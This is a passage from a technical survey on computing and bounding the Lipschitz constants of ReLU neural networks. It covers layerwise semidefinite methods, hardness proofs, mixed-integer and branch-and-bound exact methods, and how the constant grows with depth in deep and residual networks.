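| Product of layer norms | +213% | +997% |

FastLip was the most accurate of these methods on the small boxes, where it took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 21 seconds for LipSDP. Over the whole cube, far more neurons can switch, and FastLip's error was ten times as large as LipSDP's. LipSDP ignores the input set, so its bound does not grow with the set. Jordan and Dimakis had to multiply LipSDP's Euclidean bounds by the square root of the number of inputs to convert them to the other norm. This factor is 28 for MNIST but only about 3 for the synthetic data, which puts LipSDP at a disadvantage on MNIST. They used the faulty variant of LipSDP, so its figures are not certified bounds, although on average they were above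 the true constants.

### Solving the semidefinite program layer by layer

The semidefinite program is poorly suited to deep networks, because it handles all layers in one large matrix, and to small balls, because its standard form gives only a global bound. Xu and Sivaranjani address both problems.

Each layer's slope inequalities involve only that layer and the one before it, so the large matrix has nonzero blocks only on and next to its diagonal. The condition on it is therefore equivalent to a sequence of small conditions. For ReLU layers whose neurons are all undecided, the sequence starts with M_0 = I and continues with

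M_l = Λ_l − ¼ Λ_l W_l M_(l−1)^(−1) W_lᵀ Λ_l,

where Λ_l is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers for layer l. Xu and Sivaranjani call M_l a messenger matrix. It confines the changes in the layer's output to an ellipsoid, because every real change satisfies

Δh_lᵀ M_l Δh_l ≤ ‖Δx‖².

The final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_(L+1) M_L^(−1) W_(L+1)ᵀ, which measures how far the output weights can stretch the last ellipsoid.

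Rewriting the condition as a sequence loses no accuracy, but choosing the multipliers one layer at a time, using at most the next weight matrix, does. Acc, the most accurate version, solves a small semidefinite program at each layer for one multiplier per neuron. Fast uses one multiplier per layer. CF also uses one per layer, but calculates it from a closed-form formula that doesn't involve the next weight matrix. For the absolute value, Acc and Fast give the exact constant of 1, while CF gives √2.

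The ellipsoids also show which neurons can switch. If w is a neuron's row of weights in layer l, its pre-activation changes by at most √(w M_(l−1)^(−1) wᵀ) per unit of distance in the input. Multiplying this rate by the ball's radius gives the half-width of a range around the pre-activation at the centre. If the range lies entirely above zero, the neuron's slope is 1, and if it lies entirely below zero, the slope is 0. The algorithm narrows the slope ranges before it chooses the layer's multipliers and moves on to the next layer. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is affine on the ball, so the algorithm multiplies its masked weights into the next matrix. If this happens in every layer, the bound is the norm of a single Jacobian and is exact.

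### What depth does to the cost

Xu and Sivaranjani timed the methods on random ReLU networks with five inputs, using a ball of radius 1 for the local ones. Their times for networks with 60 neurons per layer, in seconds, were:

| Hidden layers | LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | Acc | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 27.9 | 16.3 | 0.12 |
| 14 | 100.5 | 40.7 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 211.5 | 55.3 | 0.31 |
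| 24 | 417.2 | 35.8 | 0.31 |

The layerwise method solves one problem of roughly fixed size per layer, so its computation grows linearly with depth. Acc was faster on the deepest network than on the one before it, probably because many layers there were fully decided and needed no optimisation. Xu and Sivaranjani describe LipSDP's computation as growing exponentially with depth, but these times grow closer to the cube of depth, rising by a factor of 7.6 from 9 to 19 hidden layers. This growth still makes the full program impractical for deep networks. The usual remedy is to split the network into blocks and multiply their bounds, which brings back the weakness of the product bound on a smaller scale.

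Choosing the multipliers one layer at a time sometimes loosened Acc's bound by more than local information tightened it. In 11 of the 20 small networks, Acc's bound for the ball was larger than LipSDP's bound for the whole input space. In some of the others it was far smaller, and for the deepest network in the table it was 0.002, compared with 7.9 for LipSDP. Both are valid upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant over the ball, so a user who can compute both can take the smaller one.

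### Why undecided neurons accumulate in deeper layers

A neuron is undecided if the range of numbers it may receive includes zero, and these ranges tend to widen with depth. In a network with 128 neurons per layer and Gaussian weights at He initialisation, the average absolute weight is about 0.1. If half the neurons in a layer are on, each with a range of half-width ρ, interval arithmetic gives half-widths of about 64 × 0.1 × ρ, or 6.4ρ, in the next layer. An uncertainty of 0.001 therefore grows to more than 1 after four layers, while the numbers that the neurons receive keep roughly the same typical size. The uncertainty is then as large as those numbers, and many neurons are undecided.

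A real change to the input grows much less than interval bounds do, because positive and negative terms partly cancel. Interval arithmetic ignores this cancellation because it adds the terms' absolute values. Linear bounds and ellipsoids account for some of it, so their ranges widen more slowly.

An undecided neuron can have any slope between 0 and 1, which raises the bounds on how fast later neurons can change. The ranges of those neurons then widen, so more of them become undecided, and the bounds rise again in the layers that follow. In a small enough ball, the early layers are fully decided and the ranges stay narrow, so this growth never starts. A small reduction in the radius can therefore lower the bound greatly.

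Xu and Sivaranjani's experiment with leaky ReLU networks shows such a drop. They generated random networks with 128 neurons per layer, a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, and weight matrices with Euclidean norms between 2 and 2.5. The middle column below is for a network with 30 layers by their count, which includes the output layer.

| Acc's bound, by radius of the ball | 4 hidden layers | 29 hidden layers | 59 hidden layers |
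|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1.80 × 10^6 | 1.68 × 10^14 |
| 1 | 9.18 | 9.38 × 10^5 | 1.37 × 10^14 |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 8.47 × 10^4 | 9.29 × 10^11 |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 0.0090 | 2.91 × 10^−5 |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 0.0021 | 1.14 × 10^−5 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.0022 | 6.32 × 10^−6 |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.32 × 10^−6 |
| *Gradient norm at the centre* | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.32 × 10^−6 |
| *Product bound* | 67.0 | 3.07 × 10^10 | 4.32 × 10^21 |

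Reducing the radius from 1/5 to 1/25 lowers the bound by a factor of more than nine million with 29 hidden layers and about 3 × 10^16 with 59, but there is no comparable drop with 4. With 29 hidden layers, the bound at radius 1/25 is about six times the gradient norm at the centre, and at 1/3125 the two agree to the precision shown. The gradient norm is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, so the certified bound at 1/3125 is exact to that precision.

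The true constants of the larger balls are unknown. At radius 1/5, the constant of the 29-layer network lies between 0.0015 and 84,710, and the experiment does not show how much of that gap comes from steep regions and how much from undecided neurons. The bound rises slightly as the radius shrinks from 1/125 to 1/625, although Xu and Sivaranjani describe the decrease as monotonic. Narrower slope ranges can never worsen the best bound from the full program, but this guarantee does not cover multipliers chosen one layer at a time.

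The versions that take less computation need smaller balls to give tight bounds. For the 29-layer network, Fast still gives 67,540 at radius 1/25 and drops to 0.0069 only at 1/125. CF gives about 600,000 even at 1/3125. Its formula requires a lower slope of zero, so however small the ball is, CF treats a neuron that is always on as undecided and replaces its exact slope with the interval from 0 to 1.

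## Exact computation by splitting the input space, and why it is hard

A certified bound becomes exact once every neuron keeps one state throughout the input set. An algorithm can therefore find the exact Lipschitz constant by splitting the set until this holds on every piece that might contain the steepest region. This works for small networks, but the number of pieces can become enormous for larger ones. Under standard complexity assumptions, no algorithm can avoid a similar growth in running time on every network.

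### One hidden layer is already hard

Scaman and Virmaux considered networks of the form W_2 ReLU(W_1x), with one hidden layer and no biases. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of such a network is at most a given number. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the constant in time polynomial in the network's size.

Their proof starts from another NP-hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function on a hypercube. A special case shows the connection. Let

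f(x) = ReLU(w_1·x) + ... + ReLU(w_N·x).

The gradient is the sum of the vectors w_i whose neurons are on, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum of any subset of these vectors. Let v be that longest sum. Every vector w in the subset has w·v > 0, since otherwise removing it would make the sum longer. Every nonzero vector w outside the subset has w·v < 0, since otherwise adding it would make the sum longer. So at the input x = v, exactly the neurons in the subset are on, and the gradient is v. For the vectors (4, 0), (−3, 3) and (−3, −3), the longest sum is that of the last two, (−6, 0), so the Lipschitz constant is 6.

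N vectors have 2^N subsets. The squared length of the sum is a convex quadratic function of the 0-or-1 masks, and maximising it means minimising its negative, which is concave.

The difficulty of computing the constant exactly depends on the norm. If we measure input changes in the sum norm, the constant is the largest absolute coordinate of any gradient. For each coordinate, the best subset contains either all the vectors with a positive entry there or all those with a negative entry, so checking 2d sums is enough for d inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends this to networks of any depth in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative. These networks compute convex functions, and computing their sum-norm constant takes polynomial time, while computing the constant for the largest-coordinate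 norm takes 2^d times a polynomial. If later weights can have either sign, exact computation is NP-hard for every p-norm, even with one hidden layer.

### Approximation with two hidden layers

Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of every scalar-output ReLU network with d inputs even to within a factor of d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0. The hypothesis states that deciding whether a logical formula with three variables per clause can be true takes time exponential in the number of variables. The theorem covers the sum norm and the largest-coordinate norm on inputs.

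The proof turns a graph into a network. An independent set is a set of vertices no two of which share an edge, and the size of the largest one is notoriously hard to approximate. The network has one input x_i for each vertex. Its first hidden layer computes ψ(x_i) = ReLU(x_i + 1) − ReLU(x_i − 1) − 1, which clips x_i to the range from −1 to 1. The second hidden layer has one neuron per vertex. If vertex i has d_i neighbours, its neuron receives

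ψ(x_i) − (the sum of ψ(x_j) over the neighbours j) − (d_i + 1 − ε),

where ε is small. The d_i + 1 clipped terms can add up to at most d_i + 1, so the neuron is on only if x_i is close to 1 or above and all the neighbouring inputs are close to −1 or below. Two adjacent vertices make contradictory demands, so the neurons that are on always form an independent set.

The output is the sum of the neurons' values, each divided by d_i + 1. Each active neuron then contributes at most 1 to the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Contributions to the same entry never have opposite signs, and at a suitable input each active neuron contributes exactly 1. The Lipschitz constant for the largest-coordinate norm is therefore the size of the largest independent set.

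Suppose a graph has three vertices a, b and c, with edges a–b and b–c. Near the input (1, −1, 1), the neurons for a and c are on and contribute (1, −1, 0)/2 and (0, −1, 1)/2 to the gradient, which is therefore (½, −1, ½). The absolute values of its entries add up to 2, the size of the largest independent set, {a, c}. For the sum norm, Jordan and Dimakis add one more input that feeds every vertex neuron, so that a single entry of the gradient counts the neurons that are on.

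Froese and colleagues describe a simpler argument with a stronger conclusion. Deciding whether a network g with one hidden layer is positive anywhere is NP-hard. If g is never positive, applying one more ReLU to its output gives a network that is zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, the constant of ReLU(g(x)) is greater than 0. Approximating this constant to within any factor, however large, would distinguish the two cases. So unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method for computing upper bounds returns a positive number for some networks whose true constant is 0. This holds for every p-norm and applies to all the bounds in the previous two sections.

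### Few inputs or few layers

The independent-set construction needs one input per vertex, so it leaves open whether networks with few inputs are easier. Subdividing the regions layer by layer, as in the section on regions, lists all of them in about N^(Ld) steps, times a polynomial factor, for a network with d inputs and L layers of N neurons each. This is polynomial time if L and d are fixed, but the exponent can be large. With N = 100, L = 3 and d = 10, N^(Ld) is 10^60.

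Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Froese and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of hidden layers, the exponent on the network's size in the running time must grow in proportion to d. This rules out algorithms where d affects only a separate factor, such as one that takes 2^d times the square of the network's size. Listing the regions is therefore essentially the best possible method in the worst case.

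The proof for one hidden layer uses the problem of choosing one vertex of each colour from a graph with k colours so that every two chosen vertices share an edge. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a vertex of that colour. For each colour, a function of that colour's input has a narrow spike at each number that represents a vertex. For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of their two inputs has a spike at each sum that represents an edge. The numbers are chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. All T = k + k(k−1)/2 of these functions can be positive together only if the problem has a solution.

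One extra input shifts all the others with weight T. If the puzzle has a solution, all the spikes can rise together and the slope in that direction reaches 8T². If it has no solution, at least one function is always flat at zero, and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. With three colours, T is 6, so these values are 288 and 280. Because the gap is narrow, this construction establishes hardness only for exact computation.

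Froese and colleagues show that approximating the Lipschitz constant to within any factor is still NP-hard with a single input if depth is unlimited. In their network, the input encodes k digits in base n. Each of the first k hidden layers extracts one digit, and the remaining layers use the digits as if they were separate inputs. Depth can thus replace input dimension, and the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of layers.

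These theorems concern the worst case, and the networks in the proofs are artificial. A small trained network may be much easier.

### LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis's own exact method, LipMIP, is to write the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. General-purpose solvers often solve such problems far sooner than the worst case suggests.

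Each neuron gets a variable a, equal to 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose interval arithmetic has shown that the neuron receives a number z between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The constraints

l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua

force z to be at least 0 if a = 1 and at most 0 if a = 0. (The paper's appendix prints different limits, which would exclude valid values such as z = −2 when l = −3 and u = 1.)

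The neuron's output is the product az, which is not linear, but four linear inequalities can express it. If g is any number between m and M, with m ≤ 0 ≤ M, then p = ag is equivalent to

ma ≤ p ≤ Ma and g − M(1 − a) ≤ p ≤ g − m(1 − a).

For a = 0 the first pair gives p = 0, and for a = 1 the second pair gives p = g. Earlier programs for checking robustness encoded the forward pass this way. LipMIP uses the same inequalities for the backward pass too, where g is the derivative that arrives at the neuron from the output side. Both passes use the same variable a, so the program can use a mask only if some input in the set produces it. The solver then maximises the norm of the gradient.

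LipMIP needs an objective that can be written with linear constraints, so it works for the sum and largest-coordinate norms but not for Euclidean length. It also requires a bounded input set and a network in general position. For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes the identity but is not in general position, it would return 2 instead of the correct value, 1.

Exact values make it possible to measure the error of other methods. The table adds LipMIP and three other methods to the previous section's comparison on small MNIST boxes.

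| Method | Type of result | Time | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at 1,000 random inputs | lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% |
| CLEVER | estimate | 20.6 s | −37% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0 |
| LipMIP with fractional masks | upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% |

CLEVER evaluates 512,000 gradients and fits a statistical distribution to the largest ones to predict a maximum that the sample missed. It was still 37% too low on these boxes, which have 784 dimensions. On the networks with ten inputs it was 28% too high, so its result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The relaxation in the fourth row lets the 0/1 variables take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. It was clearly tighter than FastLip on the small boxes, but over the whole unit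 cube of the ten-input networks it was 362% too high, almost as loose as FastLip.

The 69 seconds are an average with a standard deviation of 70, so some boxes took far longer than others.

### Branch and bound on polyhedra

LipBaB, the method of Bhowmick and colleagues, works directly with pieces of the input space. Each piece is a polyhedron, stored with a list of the neurons that are on, off or undecided there. The algorithm, in the version that Splittgerber uses in ExLipBaB, runs as follows:

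1. Compute an upper bound for the whole input set from the interval Jacobian.
2. Take the piece with the largest upper bound and find the first layer in which it has an undecided neuron. Every earlier layer is affine on the piece, so the number entering that neuron is an affine function of the input, and a hyperplane separates the inputs that turn it on from those that turn it off.
3. Cut the piece along this hyperplane. Use linear programming to check which parts are non-empty and whether the cut has decided other neurons too.
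4. Bound each new piece. If it has no undecided neurons left, the norm of its Jacobian is exact, and is therefore also a lower bound on the constant of the whole set.
5. Discard any piece whose upper bound is below the best lower bound so far, and repeat from step 2 until the largest upper bound and the best lower bound meet.

For the identity network on the interval (−1, 1), the algorithm starts with the interval bound of 2. After a cut at 0, each neuron is either always active or always inactive on each half. The slope is 1 on both halves, so the algorithm stops after one cut with the exact constant of 1.

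The network ReLU(3x_1) − ReLU(4x_1 + 5x_2) shows how the algorithm can leave regions unexamined. Its gradient is (3s − 4t, −5t), where s and t are the two masks.

| Piece of the plane | Entries of the gradient | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | [−4, 3] and [−5, 0] | 6.40 | cut on the first neuron |
| x_1 > 0 | [−1, 3] and [−5, 0] | 5.83 | keep for later |
| x_1 < 0 | [−4, 0] and [−5, 0] | 6.40 | cut on the second neuron |
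| x_1 < 0, second neuron on | −4 and −5 | 6.40 | exact |
| x_1 < 0, second neuron off | 0 and 0 | 0 | exact |

In the fourth row, the lower bound rises to 6.40. The slope on the piece x_1 > 0 is at most 5.83, so the algorithm discards that piece without examining its two regions. The first upper bound was already exact, but the algorithm could confirm this only by reaching a fully decided piece.

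LipBaB handles any p-norm, including Euclidean length, because it only has to compute the norm of a known matrix. It also accepts the whole space as its input set. ExLipBaB extends LipBaB from ReLU to every piecewise linear layer. A cut then produces one piece for each state the chosen neuron can take, such as the two possible orders of a GroupSort pair. Splittgerber checked ExLipBaB against four ReLU networks from the LipBaB paper, and the constants agreed to more than ten decimal places.

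ExLipBaB can also compute the gradient at many points to start from a lower bound better than zero. On a wine-quality network with two hidden layers of 12 ReLU neurons, five million points gave a lower bound of 1.68 in under three seconds, close to the exact constant of 1.74. This greatly reduced the number of pieces in memory, but the algorithm needed as many iterations as before. It always processes the piece with the largest upper bound, so it must cut every piece whose bound is above the true constant, however good the lower bound is.

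### How long it takes

Splittgerber's running times for global Euclidean constants vary widely, even between networks of similar size.

| Data and hidden layers | ReLU | GroupSort |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, 12 and 12 neurons | 37 s | 2.4 s |
| Abalone, 16 and 16 neurons | 21 s | 358 s |
| Wine quality, 24 and 24 neurons | unfinished after 12 hours | 377 s |
| Bike sharing, 20, 16 and 8 neurons | 10.9 hours | unfinished after 24 hours |

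Neither activation is consistently faster. Splittgerber suspects that data complexity matters even more than network size, because a network trained on more complex data may divide the input space more finely.

Restricting the inputs helps considerably. For the larger GroupSort network on the wine data, Splittgerber also computed the constant on boxes around the origin.

| Half-width of the box | Exact constant | Time |
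|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| whole space | 4.23 | 377 s |

Computing the constant for the smallest box takes about a seventieth of the time of the global computation, and the result is 22% lower. A guarantee for inputs in that box can use the lower value.

The benefit of exact computation over a good certified bound varies. For the same network, the semidefinite method LipSDP gave a global bound of 4.70 in about a hundredth of a second, 11% above the exact constant. For the abalone GroupSort network it gave 8.83, almost twice the exact 4.49. Exact values can also expose mistakes, as when the faulty variant of LipSDP returned an upper bound of 5,895 for the bike-sharing ReLU network, whose constant is 10,802.

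### Stopping early, and the limits of scale

If a run stops early, the largest upper bound among the remaining pieces still bounds the constant from above, and the best lower bound so far bounds it from below. ExLipBaB lets the user choose a factor θ and stops when the upper bound is at most θ times the lower one. With θ = 1.1, for instance, the reported upper bound is at most 10% too high. LipMIP can also stop early with a valid upper bound, since its solver maintains one throughout.

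How much time this saves depends on the accuracy required. On small random networks, Jordan and Dimakis's solver took 363 seconds on average to finish. It took 133 seconds to reduce the gap between its bounds to 100%, at which point the upper bound was on average 92% too high, and 356 seconds to reduce the gap to 10%. On networks trained on synthetic data, it reached a 100% gap in 15 seconds and a 10% gap in 51 seconds, and finished in 60 seconds.

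The number of regions explains much of the difficulty. The two wine networks have 11 inputs and 24 or 48 hidden neurons. If all the neurons were in one layer, the hyperplane formula from the section on regions would give an upper bound of about 7 million regions for the smaller ReLU network and 31 billion for the larger. Doubling the neurons multiplies this bound by more than 4,000. The running time rose from 37 seconds to more than 12 hours, a factor of at least 1,100.

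Loose bounds slow the algorithm, because it can discard a piece only after the piece's upper bound falls below the true constant. For the larger GroupSort wine network, the interval bound for the whole space is 25.3, while the true constant is 4.23 and even the product of layer norms is 6.10. The algorithm therefore makes many cuts to tighten the bound rather than to locate the steepest region. Splittgerber notes that different processors could work on different pieces in parallel, but expects branch and bound to handle only the smallest convolutional networks unless it can exploit their special structure.

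## How fast the constant can grow with depth

If each of a network's L + 1 weight matrices has norm at most k, the product bound limits the Lipschitz constant to k^(L+1). Depth is in the exponent, so a small change in k has a large effect in a deep network. The table shows the limit for 49 hidden layers (50 matrices).

| Type of layer | Example of a weight matrix | Limit on the constant |
|---|---|---|
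| Contracting, k < 1 | 0.9 times the identity | 0.005 |
| Length-preserving, k = 1 | a rotation | 1 |
| Expanding, k > 1 | 1.1 times the identity | 117 |

A network reaches the limit if every matrix is k times the identity and all biases are zero. A deep network must be almost flat when k is less than 1, but it can be steep or flat when k is greater than 1.

### The tent map

A network that only multiplies its input by a large number does not need depth, since a single large weight does the same. The tent map is a better example because its slope grows exponentially while its output stays between 0 and 1. On the interval from 0 to 1, let

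T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

T rises with slope 2 from 0 to its peak of 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 with slope −2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the output of one copy is a valid input for the next, so copies can be stacked. In T(T(x)), the inner T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, and the outer T traces a complete tent. The inner T then falls back to 0, and the outer T traces a second tent. The result has four pieces, with slopes of 4 and −4. Each further copy doubles both the number of pieces and their steepness, so m copies give 2^m pieces, each with slope 2^m or −2^m.

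The Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly 2^m. All regions between 0 and 1 are equally steep, so every interval there, however small, has local constant 2^m.

Stacking m copies gives a network with m hidden layers of two neurons each. W_1 is the column (1, 1), with norm √2, and the output row is (2, −4), with norm √20. Each matrix in between has two identical rows (2, −4) and norm √40. The product bound is therefore 40^(m/2), while the true constant is 2^m. For m = 10, the constant is 1,024 and the bound is 40^5, about 10^8, which is 100,000 times too large. Rescaling the neurons helps little, because it can only reduce the bound's factor per layer from √40, about 6.3, to 6.

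### What the tent map proved about depth

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, had already used triangle waves like these to prove that some tasks are easy for deep networks but need exponentially many neurons in shallow ones. Each task is to label 2^q evenly spaced points on a line alternately 0 and 1. Adding two piecewise affine functions at most adds their piece counts, while composing them at most multiplies the counts. A network with l layers of w neurons therefore computes a function with at most (2w)^l pieces, and a function with few pieces cannot alternate often enough to label every point correctly.

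The tent composed q times labels every point correctly, using 2q layers of at most two neurons each (Telgarsky's version applies an extra ReLU to each tent). Any network with l layers and at most 2^((q−3)/l − 1) neurons per layer mislabels at least a sixth of the points. For q = 23, the deep network has 46 layers, and any two-layer network with at most 512 neurons per layer mislabels at least a sixth of the points.

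Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the result from finite sets of points to the average error over a cube of inputs. For every whole number q, there is a ReLU network with 2q³ + 8 layers and 3q³ + 12 neurons that no ReLU network with at most q layers and 2^q neurons can match to within an average error of 1/64. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the advantage to repeated composition, not to high-dimensional inputs. Telgarsky's function depends on only one coordinate, to which it applies the tent q³ + 4 times. For q = 10, its Lipschitz constant is 2^1004, or about 10^302.

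This argument depends on the steepness. A peak of the m-fold tent and the nearest zero are 2^(−m) apart, and the tent's values there differ by 1. A function with Lipschitz constant K changes by at most K/2^m between the two points, so its error at one of them is at least (1 − K/2^m)/2. For m = 10 and K = 10, that is at least 0.495, while the constant function 1/2 has an error of 0.5. Telgarsky's theorems therefore leave open whether depth still helps when the Lipschitz constant has to stay small.

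### Growth is not forced

A network with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve length, has a constant of at most 1 at any depth. The constant can even be 0. If W_1 is the identity, W_2 is minus the identity and the biases are zero, the first layer never outputs a negative number, so no neuron in the second layer ever turns on.

If all the neurons in one layer are off on a region, that layer's mask is zero, so the regional Jacobian is also zero, regardless of the other layers. For example, the output y of the ten-fold tent never exceeds 1, so adding a final neuron ReLU(y − 2) makes the function zero everywhere, although the product bound is still about 10^8.

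### Residual blocks

A residual block uses a skip connection to add its input x to the output g(x) of a branch. If g has Lipschitz constant r, the block has constant at most 1 + r, and L such blocks in a row have constant at most (1 + r)^L. Blocks with g(x) = r ReLU(x) reach this bound on positive inputs.

The skip connection also limits how much a network can shrink distances. If r is below 1, each block keeps at least a fraction 1 − r of the distance between any two inputs, by the triangle inequality. A stack of 50 blocks therefore multiplies distances by a factor between 0.005 and 117 when r = 0.1, and between 0.36 and 2.7 when r = 1/50.

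| Constant r of each branch | Limit for L = 10 | L = 50 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10^15 | 10^301 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 2 × 10^41 |
| 1/√L | 15.6 | 745 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 1/L | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Only the last row stays bounded as L grows. Multiplying out the Jacobian shows why. On one region, the Jacobian is (I + G_L) ... (I + G_1), where G_l is the Jacobian of branch l. The product has 2^L terms, one for each path through the network, since a path can take or skip each branch. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, use a similar expansion to explain why the outputs of deep residual networks explode without normalisation layers, which rescale the signal inside the network. With 50 blocks, 1,225 paths pass through exactly two branches. If r = 1/50, each of these paths contributes at most 1/2,500, so together they contribute at most 0.49. All the paths through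 j branches together contribute at most 1/j!, so the sum over all j never exceeds 2.72.

In a residual network with L blocks, multiplying each branch by 1/L keeps the Lipschitz bound from growing indefinitely with depth. If each unscaled branch has Lipschitz constant C, the bound for the whole network becomes (1 + C/L)^L, which is below e^C at every depth. The bound can still be large, because e^C is about 148 when C = 5, and training can increase C.

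*GQA-μP* (2026) also derives the 1/L scale from a stability bound for very deep networks. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proves that when branches are scaled in proportion to 1/L, training approaches a well-defined limit as depth grows. In Dherin and Munn's experiments, scaling by 1/L allowed networks with thousands of layers to train without normalisation, but their test accuracy was lower than with normalisation. Scaling by 1/√L also kept training stable and recovered much or all of the lost accuracy.

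The table shows that 1/√L gives no useful worst-case guarantee. The worst case requires every branch to stretch the same direction, which random branches rarely do. If each branch's output is perpendicular to its input, the squared length grows by a factor of only 1 + r² per layer, so r = 1/√L keeps the total growth bounded. *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for random weights. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) shows that signals can still diverge at this scale if the ReLU comes last in the branch, because its outputs are never negative and cannot cancel.

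All these limits assume that the skip connection leaves its input unchanged. Hyper-connections replace it with several parallel streams, which a learned matrix mixes at every layer, so the product of the mixing matrices can explode. *mHC* (2025) measured a gain of nearly 3,000 across the layers of such a network. To prevent this, it makes each mixing matrix doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) notes that these matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and that their products are also doubly stochastic. The algorithm in *mHC* enforces the condition only approximately, and the largest gain with it was about 1.6.

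### What steep layers cost in data

Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, used the Lipschitz constant to measure how expressive a network is. A more expressive network usually needs more data, and Telgarsky (2015) warned that a simple statistical analysis based on the constant could hide the benefits of depth. Sonoda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow*, show that the amount of data needed can grow far more slowly than the constant.

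They fix a set of allowed layers and count how many distinguishable functions result from composing up to L of them. Two functions are distinguishable if their outputs differ by more than a chosen resolution ε at some input. Their bound on the estimation error, the part of the error that comes from limited data, depends on the logarithm of this count, called the metric entropy. For ReLU networks, each "layer" is a block with one hidden ReLU layer, weights of bounded norm, and outputs clipped to a fixed bounded set. They also assume a bounded Lipschitz loss and a linear output layer of bounded norm.

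Suppose every block has Lipschitz constant at most k. Replacing each block with one that differs from it by at most δ changes the final output by at most

δ(1 + k + ... + k^(L−1)).

If k is above 1, specifying the whole network to accuracy ε requires specifying each block to an accuracy of roughly ε/k^L. With p parameters per block, the entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, is about pL(L log k + log(1/ε)). The entropy depends on k^L only through its logarithm, so it grows like L² instead of exponentially. The estimation error depends on the square root of the entropy, so with n data points it is at most of order L√(p log k / n).

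Sonoda and colleagues illustrate the possible behaviours with three pairs of ReLU maps on the interval from 0 to 1. The table shows how many compositions they could distinguish at a resolution of 0.01.

| Maximum number of layers | Contracting pair, k = 1/4 | Two clipped shifts, k = 1 | Expanding pair, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 31 | 15 | 31 |
| 6 | 31 | 28 | 127 |
| 9 | 31 | 49 | 1,023 |

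After five contracting layers, the output is within 0.001 of a constant, so the earliest layers no longer matter and the count stops at 31. The order of the shifts doesn't affect the result, only the number of each. The count stops growing once the shifts push every input to the end of the interval. Each expanding map stretches a short interval over the whole range and sends most other inputs to a fixed value. Every sequence of these maps has an input that distinguishes it from the others of the same length, so the count roughly doubles with each layer.

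For contracting blocks, and for blocks with k = 1 on a closed bounded set, the bound on the estimation error stays below a limit that does not depend on depth. For expanding blocks, the bound can grow with depth L, at a rate between √L and L. But a large Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a network hard to fit. For example, applying the tent map up to L times produces only L + 1 different functions, even though the constant reaches 2^L.

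The best depth balances the estimation error against the approximation error, the error that would remain with unlimited data. If the approximation error falls like L^(−β) and the estimation error grows like √(L^γ/n), the best depth is of order n^(1/(2β+γ)), and the total error is of order n^(−β/(2β+γ)). For expanding blocks, γ is between 1 and 2. If the target is a composition of contracting blocks, a depth of about log n / (2 log(1/k)) is enough, and further layers do not worsen the bound. These results compare a network with shallower ones built from the same blocks, not with wider ones.

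### What depth can achieve with a bounded constant

*Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that depth can keep improving accuracy while the Lipschitz constant stays bounded. The target is a function of d inputs between 0 and 1 with smoothness s > d/2 + 1, where smoothness s roughly means having s bounded derivatives. For any whole number P, a ReLU network with about P log P hidden layers approximates the target with a maximum error of order P^(−s/d). Neither the network's width nor its norm product grows with P.

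The norm product here refines the ordinary product bound. Two neurons with opposite weights and biases can never be on together, so Shi and colleagues exclude such combinations when they compute each layer's norm. For the function 1/2 − ReLU(x − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − x), the ordinary product is 2 and the refined one is 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant. Composing m copies raises the ordinary product to 2^m but leaves the refined one at 1.

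Standard constructions build smooth functions from x², which they approximate by

x − T_1(x)/4 − T_2(x)/16 − ... − T_m(x)/4^m,

where T_i is the tent composed i times. The error is at most 4^(−(m+1)). The approximation is not steep, because the slope of 2^i in each T_i is divided by 4^i. But the network computes the steep tents along the way, and in the usual representation the norm product for T_m is (6√2)^m, or about 2 × 10^9 for m = 10.

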